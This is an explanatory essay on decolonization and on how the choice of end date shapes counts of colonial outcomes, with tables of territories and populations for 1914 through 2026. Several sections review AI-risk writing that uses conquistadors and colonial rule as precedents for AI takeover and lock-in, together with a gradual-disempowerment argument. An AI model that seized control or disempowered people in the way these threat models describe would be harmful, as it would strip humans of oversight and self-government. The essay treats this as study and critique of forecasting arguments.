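# Decolonization after 1945 and the choice of end date when counting colonial outcomes

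## Why the end date matters, and how the count is used in arguments about AI

Decolonization is the end of colonial rule, by independence or by a freely chosen link with another state. Most of it happened between 1945 and 1975, when the overseas empires of Britain, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal broke up and dozens of new states took their place. People who worry about advanced AI have recently looked to colonial history, especially its early conquests, for evidence about what happens when a far more capable party meets a weaker one. A count of how often the weaker side lost control of its own affairs depends a great deal on the year in which the count ends.

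The conquest of Indonesia can count as a loss or a recovery, depending on the end date. In 1939 Indonesia was the Dutch East Indies, one of the most populous and resource-rich colonies in the world, and anyone scoring it that year would have marked it as a loss, with little sign that this would change. The Dutch regarded it as a stable model colony and, according to the survey *Decolonization as Moment and Process*, clung especially hard to an "illusion of permanence". In 1949, after a Japanese occupation and a bloody war of independence, the Netherlands handed over sovereignty. Anyone scoring Indonesia in 1960 would mark it as a recovery.

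### The terms of the count

Under colonial rule, a distant state (the ruling power) governs a territory and its people without answering to them. The colonized people lose sovereignty, which is final authority over a territory's internal and foreign affairs, recognized by other states. A reversal is the return of sovereignty to a people who had lost it to a stronger party.

Historians define decolonization in more than one way, and the choice affects what a count can show. The survey *Decolonization as Moment and Process* quotes the historian Prasenjit Duara, who concentrates on the transfer of legal and institutional control, colony by colony, to formally sovereign nation-states. This definition suits a count because it gives each territory a date, and admission to the United Nations usually followed within months. The survey itself defines decolonization as both the breakup of several intercontinental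 empires within about three decades and the collapse of the idea that rule by outsiders could be legitimate. The second part of that definition calls for some caution in counting cases. If the norm changed across the world at roughly the same time, a hundred independence days are not a hundred separate pieces of evidence, and may be closer to local versions of one large event.

In forecasting, a reference class is the set of past cases that a new case is taken to resemble, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. The end date is the year when the count stops and each case's outcome is recorded. Suppose ten hypothetical societies fell under foreign rule, and nine were still under it in 1939 but only two in 1975. The base rate for "still subjugated" would be 90 percent with the first end date and 20 percent with the second, and both figures would be calculated correctly.

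Forecasters who start from a base rate and then adjust it tend to do better than those who reason only from the details of the case. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, applied this method to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. His reference classes include newly dominant species, governments and corporations, past inventions and defective products. His summary list does not include colonial contact. His starting estimates of the chance that AI will control the resources humans now hold ranged from 5 to 60 percent, depending on how he combined the classes. He also addressed the common objection that the method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing its preferred set of cases. He found the objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others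 and it helps to know which ones a high or low estimate requires.

Two people who agree on every case in the class can still get opposite rates if they choose different end dates. Freitas-Groff gives figures for ten years, for fifty years and for the whole duration of an event, and the length of such a window has the same effect as an end date. A fifty-year window starting with the European partition of Africa in 1885 would end in 1935, when nearly the whole continent was under colonial rule.

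### A short timeline

European states built their overseas empires piecemeal from about 1500. A first round of breakups came between the 1770s and the 1820s, when most of the American colonies became independent, though except in Haiti, power went mainly to settlers and their descendants. Elsewhere, expansion continued through the nineteenth century and brought most of Africa and Southeast Asia under foreign rule. Historians usually date the imperial peak, when overseas empires ruled most widely, to 1914 or 1939. Germany lost its colonies in the First World War, but the other ruling powers kept theirs, and Japan enlarged the empire it had begun in 1895, then lost it in 1945. A second round followed after 1945, with independence for India and Pakistan in 1947, Indonesia in 1949, much of Africa around 1960, and the Portuguese colonies in the mid-1970s. *Decolonization as Moment and Process*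 counts about 644 million people living in dependent territories in 1938. Some 2 million live in the territories that the United Nations still lists as non-self-governing.

### Kokotajlo's conquistadors

The colonial record entered arguments about AI mostly through the early conquests. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), a blog post for the research group AI Impacts, did the most to introduce it. Kokotajlo thought the conquistadors were counterexamples to a simple model of conquest, which he spelled out later that year in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. On that model, an AI that starts in a laboratory with almost no money or territory would need god-like powers to overcome the rest of the world combined.

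Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and 13 horses. He took the Mexica (Aztec) emperor hostage and recruited peoples who resented Mexica rule. By the final assault on the capital in 1521, he had roughly 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He seized the emperor at a meeting and governed for a time through puppet rulers. Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque carried out a Portuguese plan to seize the strategic ports of the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. In several battles his opponents had more cannon than he did.

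Kokotajlo attributed the conquests to slightly better technology and to strategic and diplomatic skill. He put that skill down to experience, because the Spanish and Portuguese, unlike their opponents, had done this sort of thing before. He inferred that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region quickly, and that takeover by a modestly superior AI is less implausible than people sometimes suppose. He acknowledged that he was not a historian and that three case studies prove nothing about AI.

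Critics mainly objected that if smallpox caused the Spanish victory, Spanish skill and technology mattered much less. Kokotajlo first added a caveat about "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading several histories. In a follow-up, *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he noted that Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for several months before the disease arrived, and put the chance of a Spanish victory without smallpox at more than 10 percent and possibly above 50. The objection doesn't apply to the Portuguese case, which involved no plague.

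For a count of outcomes, the dates when the essay's accounts end matter more. The account of Mexico ends in 1521 with a line about the Spanish later betraying their allies, that of Peru in 1572 with Spanish dominance complete, and that of the Indian Ocean in 1513. Mexico became independent in 1821 and Peru a few years later. Goa, which Afonso took in 1510, stayed Portuguese until India annexed it in 1961. These later events don't weaken the essay's argument, which is about how a small force seizes power, and a single clear case is enough to show that something can happen. But the essay offers very little on how long seized power lasts, and it doesn't claim that the conquered lost for good.

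Even with a later end date, it is doubtful whether the independence of Mexico and Peru counts as a reversal for the Mexica or the Inca. Independence put power largely in the hands of people of Spanish descent, and the new American republics went on dispossessing their indigenous inhabitants for a long time.

Some of Kokotajlo's readers questioned him about duration. One commenter on *predictions questions about conquistadors* pointed out that nobody in 1800 expected the world of 1890, and that the age of Cortés looks different from each later century. Kokotajlo replied that conquest should be dated by when resistance stops being realistic. If the conquered have no realistic chance of expelling the invaders after some time T, then they have been conquered by T, even if the worst consequences come a century later. This is a serious defence of an early end date, but it requires someone to judge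 at T that no realistic chance remains, and that judgment can be wrong. The Dutch would have made it about Indonesia with some confidence in 1939, six years before Indonesia declared independence.

Another exchange, in the comments on *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, was about whether conquest is profitable. One commenter supposed that holding a newly conquered region is a net loss for about a generation. Kokotajlo replied that Cortés launched new expeditions with native armies immediately after his victory, and that empires could hardly grow if territory usually cost more than it yielded. Others brought up the Mongol empire, which split within a generation of its greatest extent, and a native rebellion in Mexico that ended only in 1933, but the discussion went little further into what makes rule last.

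### Wider uses of the record

By 2026 writers on AI risk were drawing on much more of colonial history. One essay, written with extensive help from an AI system, lists thirteen ways artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could go wrong, with historical precedents for each. Most of the colonial cases come under the first, takeover by a more capable party. Cortés, Pizarro and the Portuguese appear again, along with the British colonization of Australia, the Scramble for Africa and the East India Company, the trading firm that came to govern much of India. The general claim is that a stronger newcomer rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and locks in a system that the original inhabitants cannot undo.

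All of these cases are decent evidence that a stronger party can take control, but some support the idea of lock-in and others count against it. Aboriginal Australians never regained sovereignty over their continent, whereas British rule in India ended in 1947 and most of Africa was independent within about eighty years of the Scramble for Africa.

The Berkman Klein Center's *AI Raj* (2025) summarizes an argument by the political scientist Allison Stanger that has a similar gap. Stanger compares the East India Company's gradual colonization of the subcontinent with the much faster entry of technology firms, and of the US government's DOGE initiative, into American public life. She warns that without intervention, democracies risk "permanent subordination to unelected digital sovereigns". The Company is a good precedent for a commercial body gradually becoming a government, but a poor one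 for permanent rule, since the British Crown took over its territories in 1858 and left them less than a century later.

In *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts*, Claire Zabel asked instead what the weaker side could have done. Zabel, who says she is a layperson, compared the Mexica, the Māori of New Zealand and Aboriginal Australians. She was struck by how little hindsight helps in the Mexica case. Killing Cortés might have given the Mexica more time or brought a harsher expedition. The Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Mexica, did fairly well by allying early with the Spanish, gaining tribute exemptions and the right to bear arms. But it is hard to know whether everyone could have had such terms, or whether the Tlaxcala's gains came from their neighbours' losses.

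Her other two cases show how far outcomes varied under the same ruling power. The Māori lost most of their land but kept more than Aboriginal Australians did, and they kept some legal standing through the Treaty of Waitangi, which many chiefs signed with the British Crown. The British treated Australia as *terra nullius*, nobody's land. Zabel attributes the difference to the Māori having adopted firearms quickly, built strong fortifications and had leaders the British could negotiate with. The British also settled New Zealand about fifty years later than Australia, and by then a humanitarian movement had made the treatment of Aboriginal Australians something of a scandal. She therefore advises a weaker party to narrow the technological gap fast, coordinate, learn how the stronger side works, and show any power it has to harm that side without provoking reprisals.

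Zabel's comparison distinguishes degrees of loss, which a count of sovereign and non-sovereign territories would miss. But like much of the writing about AI, it is biased toward places where colonists or their descendants kept power. Australia and New Zealand are settler colonies, where incomers became the majority or took lasting control, and in Mexico the descendants of Europeans inherited the state. The decolonization of 1945 to 1975 happened mostly in Asia, Africa and the Caribbean, so a writer who draws cases mainly from the Americas and Australasia will find few reversals at any end date, even though there were a great many in Africa.

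### The dispute

Those who favour a later end date argue that the record up to the present shows that subjugation is usually temporary. Stopping the count at the imperial peak, they say, repeats the mistake people made at the time of assuming that colonial rule would last. After 1945 a number of colonial experts accepted that rule in Asia was ending, but *Decolonization as Moment and Process* recounts that almost all of them believed it would last in Africa. They knew the colonies well, yet were proved wrong within about fifteen years. On this view, anyone who now calls a future AI regime permanent should worry about making the same mistake, and a history that ends in 1521 or 1939 does not help them avoid it.

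The other side accepts the dates but denies that the precedent applies to AI. Colonial rule ended partly because the ruling powers depended on the people they governed and partly because their own publics turned against it, and advanced AI might remove those reasons. A ruler that needs no workers, soldiers or clerks from among its subjects would have little to fear from a strike or a boycott. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of this worry, though its subject is modern society and not empire. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that as AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, it can weaken the means by which people control those systems, including voting and consumer choice, without any conquest. They fear disempowerment, in which humanity loses the ability to steer its own future, whether or not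 people survive.

Earlier history also gives this side some support. Before the twentieth century, people generally assumed that when an empire fell, another would replace it. Decolonization after 1945 was unusual, so a later end date captures that event as well as the passage of time. A count that stopped in 1750 would have included many empires that ended but relatively few conquered peoples who governed themselves afterwards.

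Defenders of the later date can answer that an observer in 1939 could also have listed persuasive reasons why colonial rule would last, starting with modern weapons and control of world finance. So, they can argue, failing to see how a regime will end is weak evidence that it will not. Their opponents reply that the same argument would count against any claim of permanence, including true ones, and that some peoples did not outlast their conquerors. The disagreement is partly about history and partly about whether the forces that ended colonial rule would work against any kind of domination or only against the rule of humans over other humans.

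## Counting the same territories in 1914, 1939, 1975 and today

Counts for different years should use the same list of territories, the same definition of "under colonial rule" and the same day of the year. If the list changes, the total can rise or fall without any territory changing hands. This could happen if the colonies of 1914 came from an old atlas and those of 2026 from the United Nations' current list, because different people drew up the two lists for different purposes.

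### Ten territories

For the ten cases below, a territory is under colonial rule in a given year if a distant state has the final say over its internal government on 31 December. Any territory that meets this test counts, whatever it is called, including colonies, protectorates (where a local ruler stays in place under foreign control) and mandates (territories that the League of Nations assigned to a ruling power after the First World War). The choice of day can change the result. Angola became independent on 11 November 1975, so a count on 1 January of that year would still place it under Portugal.

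Most of the dates come from COLDAT, the Colonial Dates Dataset. *Introducing COLDAT* (Becker 2019) merges four older datasets into one list of when eight European states began and ended their rule over each of today's countries outside Europe. For each start and end, it gives both the latest date and the average date across the four sources. The table uses the latest dates, except for Indonesia, Egypt, Australia and New Caledonia.

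| Territory | Ruling power | Rule began | Rule ended | 1914 | 1939 | 1975 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Britain | 1857 | 1947 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Indonesia | Netherlands | 1623 | 1949 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Vietnam | France | 1887 | 1954 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Algeria | France | 1848 | 1962 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Egypt | Britain | 1882 | 1922 | Yes | No | No | No |
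| Ghana | Britain | 1874 | 1957 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DR Congo | Belgium | 1885 | 1960 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Angola | Portugal | 1576 | 1975 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Australia | Britain | 1788 | 1901 | No | No | No | No |
| New Caledonia | France | 1853 | Not ended | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nine of the ten territories were under colonial rule in 1914, eight in 1939 and one in 1975, and the same one is under colonial rule today. The ten are not a random sample, and several are included because they are hard to score, so the percentages apply only to these ten.

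The start dates are much less certain than the end dates. Becker's latest date for the beginning of British rule in India is 1857, but his average is 1803. His sources place the start of Portuguese rule in Mozambique anywhere between 1505 and 1885, because Portugal held coastal posts for centuries before it controlled the interior. Angola's start date of 1576 is uncertain for the same reason. This uncertainty would matter a good deal for a study of how long colonial rule lasted, but it doesn't change any entries in the last four columns.

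For Indonesia, Becker's latest end date is 1962, when the Dutch gave up western New Guinea. The table uses 1949, when they handed over nearly everything else.

Egypt is harder to classify. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 and declared it a protectorate in December 1914, days before the first scoring date. In 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent but kept control of defence, the security of imperial communications, the protection of foreigners and minorities, and the government of Sudan. British troops stayed, and in 1942 they surrounded the king's palace to force a change of government. The "no" for 1939 is therefore the least certain entry in the table. Becker's latest date for the end of British rule is 1935, and his average date is 1926. Both dates give a "no" for 1939, but a count with an end date of 1930 would put Egypt under British rule by the latest date and not by the average.

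Whether Australia counts as a colony in 1914 depends on which powers the rule considers. Its colonies had federated in 1901 under their own parliament, and by 1914 it was a dominion, meaning a self-governing country within the British Empire (The Map as History, *Emigration of Europeans to the far corners of the world*). Yet when Britain declared war in August 1914, Australia was at war too, without making that decision itself. Becker's definition of a colony covers foreign domination of "domestic and/or foreign affairs", and his latest date for the end of Australia's colonial status is 1919, while his average is 1904. The gap is wider for Canada, where his four sources end British rule in 1866, 1867, 1867 and 1919. The table follows internal government, because after 1901 the people who governed Australia lived there and answered to voters there. Those voters were overwhelmingly settlers,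 so the entry records their position and not that of Aboriginal Australians.

New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific with about 265,000 people, is missing from COLDAT. Roughly 41 percent of its inhabitants are indigenous Kanaks, most of whom favour independence, and about 24 percent are Europeans, who mostly oppose it. *New Caledonia's Election to Set the Stage for New Talks With France* (Wilson, 2026) reports that voters rejected independence by 57 percent in 2018 and 53 percent in 2020. In a third vote in 2021, 96.5 percent voted against independence, but most Kanaks boycotted it and the independence movement has never accepted the result. In 2024, the French government's plan to let thousands of recent settlers vote in territorial elections set off deadly unrest. A later agreement with France on the territory's status has fallen through.

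New Caledonia could be scored "yes" because Paris can still decide who votes there, or "no" because a majority twice chose to stay with France, on an electoral roll limited to Kanaks and long-term settlers. The question also remains open in diplomacy. Vanuatu called for the territory's decolonization at the UN General Assembly on 28 September 2026, as Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes reported in *Le Vanuatu porte la décolonisation de "Kanaky Nouvelle-Calédonie"* (2026).

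The UN's official list of non-self-governing territories is an unreliable basis for the count, because governments negotiate the list and territories are added or removed for reasons unrelated to who rules them. France stopped reporting on New Caledonia in 1947, and the General Assembly put the territory back on the list only in 1986. A count based on the list would therefore classify New Caledonia as free in 1975 and colonized today, although French rule never stopped.

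Puerto Rico shows the same problem on a larger scale, since it has more inhabitants than all the territories on the UN list together. The UN took it off the list in 1953, but its decolonization committee still holds hearings on it. Velez Gonzalez (2026) reports in *United States calls for ending UN decolonization committee, citing Puerto Rico hearings* that the United States cited those hearings in October 2026 when it called for an end to the committee's mandate.

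### World totals by territory

Becker's dataset covers all 151 states outside Europe that existed at the end of 2016. If each is counted once, using his latest dates, 95 (63 percent) were under European rule in 1914, 93 (62 percent) in 1939, 14 (9 percent) at the end of 1975 and none today.

Most of the 14 were small islands in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Zimbabwe, then called Rhodesia, was by far the largest and the most doubtful case. Its white settler government had declared independence in 1965, but no other state recognized it, and Becker counts the country as British until 1980. Rhodesia would drop out of the count under the internal-government rule, as Australia does in 1914.

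Some published totals are higher than these. NewsBlur's *The Number of European Colonies by Country (1450-2000)*, a repost of a popular chart, puts the peak at 101 colonies in 1914. Its figures come from a later version of the same dataset, and they are higher largely because of double counting. Our World in Data's *Number of European overseas colonies* explains that a country with two colonizers in the same year counts twice in the world total. For example, Cameroon, which Britain and France divided between them, counts as two colonies. Counting Becker's original dates this way gives 103 for 1914 instead of 95.

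### Why 1914 and 1939 differ

Becker's count fell from 95 to 93 between the two dates because ten countries left it and eight joined. Only about half of those changes reflect a real gain or loss of self-government, so the net fall of two is a poor measure of any retreat from the imperial peak.

Five of the ten departures were genuine on Becker's definition. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and South Africa gained control of their foreign affairs, and Egypt gained partial independence. The other five were Namibia, Papua New Guinea, Samoa, Palau and the Marshall Islands. Germany had governed all or part of each of them in 1914, and after the war the League of Nations assigned the German territories to South Africa, Australia, New Zealand and Japan. None of those four is among the eight European rulers in COLDAT, so the dataset shows colonial rule ending in territories that had only changed rulers.

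Among the eight arrivals, Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and Israel cover lands that Britain and France took over from the defeated Ottoman Empire as mandates, and Qatar became a British protectorate in 1916. Europeans already ruled the other three, Niger, Zambia and Zimbabwe, in 1914. They appear to be new because at least one of Becker's sources dates the start of rule to the 1920s, and his latest-date version uses that date. Correcting these three and the five false departures brings the 1914 and 1939 totals to 98 each. Removing the dominions from the 1914 total as well, in line with the rule used for the ten cases, would make the 1939 total slightly higher.

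So the mandates changed the count less than the political map might suggest, because most of their inhabitants had already been living under colonial rule. League of Nations figures that Istmat reproduces show about 13 million people in the African mandates in the mid-1920s, nearly all of them former subjects of Germany. The Middle Eastern mandates were the additions to the count, though one could argue that the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire were already under foreign rule and so also only changed hands.

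Iraq does not appear in 1914 or 1939 because Britain ruled it under a mandate from 1920 to 1932. Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1936 and lost it in 1941, so Ethiopia would be a colony in 1939 and at none of the other dates, but Becker does not list it at all. Scoring at widely spaced end dates will always miss short episodes that fall between them, like Iraq's, and give full weight to those that include one, like Ethiopia's.

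COLDAT covers only territories outside Europe, so it excludes Ireland. In 1914 Ireland was part of the United Kingdom and elected members of the British parliament. From 1922 most of it was a self-governing dominion. Historians disagree about whether to call it a colony. Including it would add one to the 1914 total and nothing to the 1939 total.

Japan's empire is also missing, and it is the largest omission by population. Japan held Taiwan and Korea in both 1914 and 1939. It also seized Manchuria in 1931 and much of eastern China after 1937, so any count that includes Japan's empire will show 1939 well above 1914. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Did Decolonization Reshape the World?* says Japan ruled more than 200 million people across thirteen present-day countries. That figure describes the wartime empire, after Japan had taken Indonesia, Burma, Malaya, the Philippines and other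 places, so it does not apply to 1939.

Britain ruled about as many territories in 1939 as it had in 1914, but these totals don't show how unstable the period felt. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, describes a British contemporary who thought the empire was close to collapse because of Ireland's break with London, the negotiations over Egypt and the mass unrest in India. A forecaster who drew the same conclusion in the early 1920s would have been roughly 25 years early.

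### Counting people instead of territories

The United Nations estimates that 750 million people, almost a third of humanity, lived in non-self-governing territories when it was founded in 1945. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since then. Seventeen territories, with fewer than 2 million people in total, remain on the UN list of non-self-governing territories.

Figures for the earlier dates are rougher. The historian Bouda Etemad's published estimates for every colony in 1913 and 1938 are the usual starting point, though Federico and Tena-Junguito (2023), in *How many people on earth?*, point out that he does not detail his sources. The survey *Decolonization as Moment and Process* gives the 1938 total of about 644 million already mentioned. A table of colonial populations in 1939 in a French school textbook, Editis' *L'Europe et le monde dominé*, adds up to about 654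 million, but seems to include Canada, which had some 11 million people and governed itself.

Lenin's 1916 notebooks, published by the Marxists Internet Archive, can provide a contemporary figure for 1914. He counted both countries and people, much as this section does, and arrived at 74 colonies with 519 million inhabitants, though he put question marks beside many of his entries. About 25 million of these people lived in what he called eastern Europe and its part of Asia, which an overseas count would leave out. British figures suggest that he was not far off. Wikipedia's *Demographics of the British Empire* puts the empire's population outside the United Kingdom at about 400 million in 1913, including the dominions.

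Federico and Tena-Junguito's estimates of world population, about 1.8 billion in 1913 and 2.2 billion in 1938, supply the denominators.

| End date | Present-day states under European rule, of 151 | People under colonial rule | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | 95 | About 520 million | About 29% |
| 1939 | 93 | About 644 million | About 29% |
| 1975 | 14 | Under 20 million | Under 0.5% |
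| 2026 | 0 | Under 2 million | About 0.02% |

The 1975 figure is a rough sum that includes about 6 million people in Rhodesia and more than 4 million in Hong Kong. The two middle columns cover different sets of places, because the population estimates include territories that never became states, while the count of 151 excludes them.

The number of colonized people grew by more than a fifth between 1914 and 1939, while their share of the world's population hardly changed. Most of the increase came from population growth. The British Empire's population rose from 458 million in 1922 to 531 million in 1938, according to Seshat's *Social Complexity*, a historical database, although the empire gained almost no land in those years and Iraq became independent.

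These totals have wide margins of error. Natural growth would explain only about half of the increase from 644 million in 1938 to the UN's 750 million in 1945, so the two totals must rest on different lists of territories, different censuses or both. Federico and Tena-Junguito found that 24 of 42 colonial censuses in Africa were more than 10 percent below modern estimates. The League of Nations warned in its yearbook, also on Istmat, that most so-called colonial censuses covered only the white population, and that estimates for some African territories could differ by a factor of two. An error of that size in a small colony hardly affects the world total, because most of the world's colonized people lived in India.

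British India, which then included Pakistan, Bangladesh and Burma, had about 304 million people in 1913, just under three-fifths of everyone under colonial rule. India still accounted for about the same share in 1939, although Burma had become a separate colony by then. In COLDAT, by contrast, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh are three of 93 countries.

With an end date of 1950, the result depends on whether territories or people are counted. On Becker's dates, 82 countries were still under European rule that year, against 93 in 1939, so by number of territories colonial rule had survived the war largely intact. By population, most of the colonized world was already free. India and Pakistan had become independent in 1947 and Indonesia in 1949, and together they had held about seven in ten of the people under colonial rule before the war.

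More territories became independent in 1960 than in any other year, including seventeen African countries. Those seventeen had around 100 million people in total, perhaps a quarter of the number who left British rule in August 1947.

New Caledonia is one of the ten territories but has only about one in eight thousand of the people who now live in them. Population is the better measure of how much of humanity lived under foreign rule, or of how many people regained some control over their affairs. It is a poor measure of how often colonial rule ends, because one case has three-fifths of the weight and largely determines the result. Counting territories reduces the influence of any single case, but it gives Tuvalu, with a few thousand inhabitants, the same weight as India. It also counts the seventeen African independences of 1960 separately, though many followed from the same decisions in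 Paris.

### Territories missing from the lists

The zero for 2026 in the COLDAT column is suspect because it follows from how Becker chose the territories. He built the dataset to study how colonial rule shaped today's countries, so he started with the states that exist now and looked back to see who had ruled them. Only sovereign states could be included. The share of colonized territories in the dataset that gained or regained sovereignty is therefore 100 percent, and it would be 100 percent whatever had happened to the territories that never became states.

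This is a selection effect, in which the way cases enter a dataset partly determines the result. Judging the survival rate of new companies from a directory of companies still trading would have the same problem. The remedy is to list the territories at the early date and follow each one forward. A rough correction is to add the UN's 17 remaining territories, all of which were dependencies in 1939, to the 93 on Becker's list, for a total of 110. This raises the share still not self-governing by the UN's standard from zero to 15 percent.

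Other territories left colonial rule without becoming sovereign states. Martinique, Guadeloupe and Réunion became departments of France in 1946, Hawaii became a state of the United States in 1959, and Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997. Some of these cases may count as decolonization, because the United Nations accepts free association or integration with an independent state, as well as independence, as ways to reach self-government. A list of sovereign states leaves them all out. This omission greatly biases a count of territories but has very little effect on a count of people, since nearly all of these places have small populations.

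COLDAT has other problems that do not bias the counts in any particular direction. Our World in Data notes that the dataset omits Dutch rule in Malaysia and Sri Lanka and all Danish and Swedish colonies. Becker's table also lists Thailand as a French colony until 1941, although historians generally describe it as the only Southeast Asian country that Europeans never colonized.

A list that starts from the states of the past has the opposite bias. *Codebook International System(s) Dataset (ISD), Version 2* (Butcher and Griffiths 2020) lists 482 states that existed at some time between 1816 and 2016. To qualify, a state needed at least 10,000 people, autonomy over them, and sovereignty that other relevant powers either acknowledged or did not contest. The list records how each state ended, with colonization as one possible cause, so it includes many of the states that did not survive and that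 COLDAT's method misses.

Becker used the Correlates of War project's list of states to choose his 151 countries. For the years before 1920, that list includes only states with more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from abroad. Griffiths and Butcher (2013), in *Introducing the International System(s) Dataset (ISD), 1816–2011*, objected that this test depended on relations with Britain and France and so excluded entire regional systems of states. Many of the excluded states were African and Asian kingdoms that Europeans later conquered.

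Butcher and Griffiths added 120 states in their second version, all with end dates, the latest in 1944. Some were German principalities that disappeared during unification. Many others were kingdoms, sultanates and emirates in Africa and Asia, such as Benin (in present-day Nigeria), which ended in 1897, and Bunyoro (in Uganda), which ended in 1893. Only three of the 120, Fiji, Tonga and New Zealand, share their name and land with a present-day country, and the New Zealand entry refers to a short-lived Māori confederation.

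The two approaches treat Bali very differently. Five of the Balinese kingdoms on the register ended between 1900 and 1911, as the Dutch completed their conquest, and none has been a state since. COLDAT does not list them separately but includes their territory in Indonesia, which counts as a single colony that became independent. The register therefore has five permanent losses where COLDAT has part of one recovery. Neither can show whether Indonesian independence restored anything to the Balinese.

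The register has gaps too. It omits New Caledonia, which was never a state by its criteria and is also missing from COLDAT. It also omits societies with no central government or with fewer than 10,000 people, including most of the peoples of Australia before 1788. Colonization often damaged these societies most, and a count built from either list will leave them out at every end date.

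## Deciding what counts as regaining sovereignty

The British colony of the Gold Coast became the sovereign state of Ghana in March 1957. Any count of territories will class this as regaining sovereignty, although no state of Ghana had existed there when the British arrived. The new country took its name from a medieval empire hundreds of miles away. Britain had assembled the colony from coastal towns, northern kingdoms and chiefdoms, and the inland empire of Asante, which it fought several times and annexed in 1902. In the years before independence, many Asante campaigned for a federation because they feared rule from the coast, but the new state was largely centralized.

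Calling this a reversal requires judging who regained sovereignty and how much power was transferred, and people who agree on every date may disagree on both.

### Territory, state and people

Sovereignty might return to a territory (the land inside the colonial borders), to a precolonial state (the government that the ruling power overthrew or took over), or to the conquered people and their descendants, whatever country they now live in. In Ghana, the territory became sovereign but the Asante state did not. The Asante people got a share of sovereignty as voters and officeholders in a country where they are one of several large groups. In the strict sense, a reversal is the return of sovereignty to a people, so the Asante people's share matters most here, but it is also the hardest to score.

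Morocco is a much easier case to classify. It had been independent for centuries when France and Spain divided it into protectorates in 1912. The sultan stayed on the throne under French supervision. France exiled Sultan Mohammed V in 1953, had to let him return two years later, and in 1956 recognized Morocco's independence under him. The dynasty, the name and most of the land were the same as in 1912. Cambodia also kept its monarchy under a French protectorate that began in 1863, and it became independent in 1953 under King Norodom Sihanouk.

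Even Cambodia regained a different degree of sovereignty from the one it had lost. It had more control over its foreign affairs in 1953 than in 1862, before the French came, when its kings paid tribute to both Siam and Vietnam. Such arrangements were common. Butcher and Griffiths (2025), in *Before Colonization*, found that most of the non-Western states they studied in the nineteenth century governed through vassals who had a good deal of autonomy. Borders were fuzzy, and two states could claim the same place. Where sovereignty was already a matter of degree before colonization, it may be impossible to say exactly what would count as fully restoring it.

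The Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization* mentions Cambodia, Korea and Fiji as states that "died" and came back. Fiji came back in name only. The Fijian kingdom in Butcher and Griffiths' register of states lasted from 1871 to 1874. When Fiji became independent in 1970, about half its people were descended from labourers and traders who had come from India under British rule.

Like Morocco, Buganda, a kingdom on Lake Victoria, kept most of its own institutions under a protectorate. Its king, the kabaka, stayed on the throne, and its parliament and chiefs went on working. But Britain governed it in the same protectorate as Bunyoro, Ankole, Toro and many peoples who had no kings. Buganda's parliament declared independence at the end of 1960, but Britain ignored the declaration and in 1962 made Uganda independent as a single country. For a few years Buganda had a federal status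 inside Uganda, and the kabaka served as the country's ceremonial president. In May 1966 Milton Obote, the former prime minister who had taken over the presidency a few weeks earlier, sent the army to storm the kabaka's palace. A new constitution abolished the kingdoms the following year. Buganda's monarchy was restored in 1993 as a cultural institution with no power to govern.

Borders mostly explain the contrast with Morocco. Ruling powers transferred sovereignty to colonies, so a precolonial state had a good chance of returning if it was more or less the only one in its colony. In 1964, African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited at independence, which ruled out most remaining claims.

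Decolonization took away what autonomy India's princely states had left. Butcher and Griffiths date the end of Jaisalmer, a desert kingdom in Rajasthan, to 1818, when its ruler accepted the protection of the East India Company, but its maharajas still ran its internal affairs for another 130 years. When Britain left in 1947, its treaties with more than 500 such states lapsed. The rulers were legally free to choose their own future, but nearly all quickly joined India or Pakistan, and the Indian army took Hyderabad, the most populous state, in 1948. Jaisalmer became part of the new state of Rajasthan in 1949. Its dynasty lost its remaining powers, and its former subjects voted in India's first general election a few years later. Jaisalmer would therefore be a permanent loss in a count of precolonial states but probably a gain in a count of peoples.

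It is uncertain whether independence restored sovereignty to every people in a former colony, because some did not accept their new rulers as their own. Leaders of the Nagas, who live in the hills between India and Burma, declared independence the day before India did. Their best-known leader, A. Z. Phizo, rejected Indian rule, turned to insurgency and went into exile. Scoring 1947 as a reversal for the Nagas therefore contradicts the position their leaders took at the time.

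### State death and reappearance

Political scientist Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) reports that about half the countries on a map of the world in 1816 no longer exist. Linda Kinstler's *How States Die* (2026) cites a lower rate from the same book, with 66 of 207 states having died by 2000, most of them violently. The 207 only makes sense as a total for 1816 to 2000, including the dozens of states created after 1945, though Kinstler describes them all as states of 1816. Fazal's *State Death in the International System* (2004) found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945. Counting so many new states when few were dying lowers the rate from about half to about a third.

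Both figures depend on what counts as a state. Fazal started from the Correlates of War list, which she too found Eurocentric. She kept the project's population threshold and added places that had signed a treaty of alliance, commerce or navigation with Britain or France. These additions brought in more of Asia and Africa, but a kingdom with no European treaty still could not be recorded as a state death, because it was never counted as a state.

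Butcher and Griffiths dropped that requirement and count about 219 states in 1820, compared with 23 on the Correlates of War list. There are between 193 and 196 today. Most of the states they added were in Africa and Asia and had disappeared by the early twentieth century. Butcher, writing for Rorotoko (2025), suggests this may be the largest extinction of states in history. "Half" is therefore probably too low for the world outside Europe.

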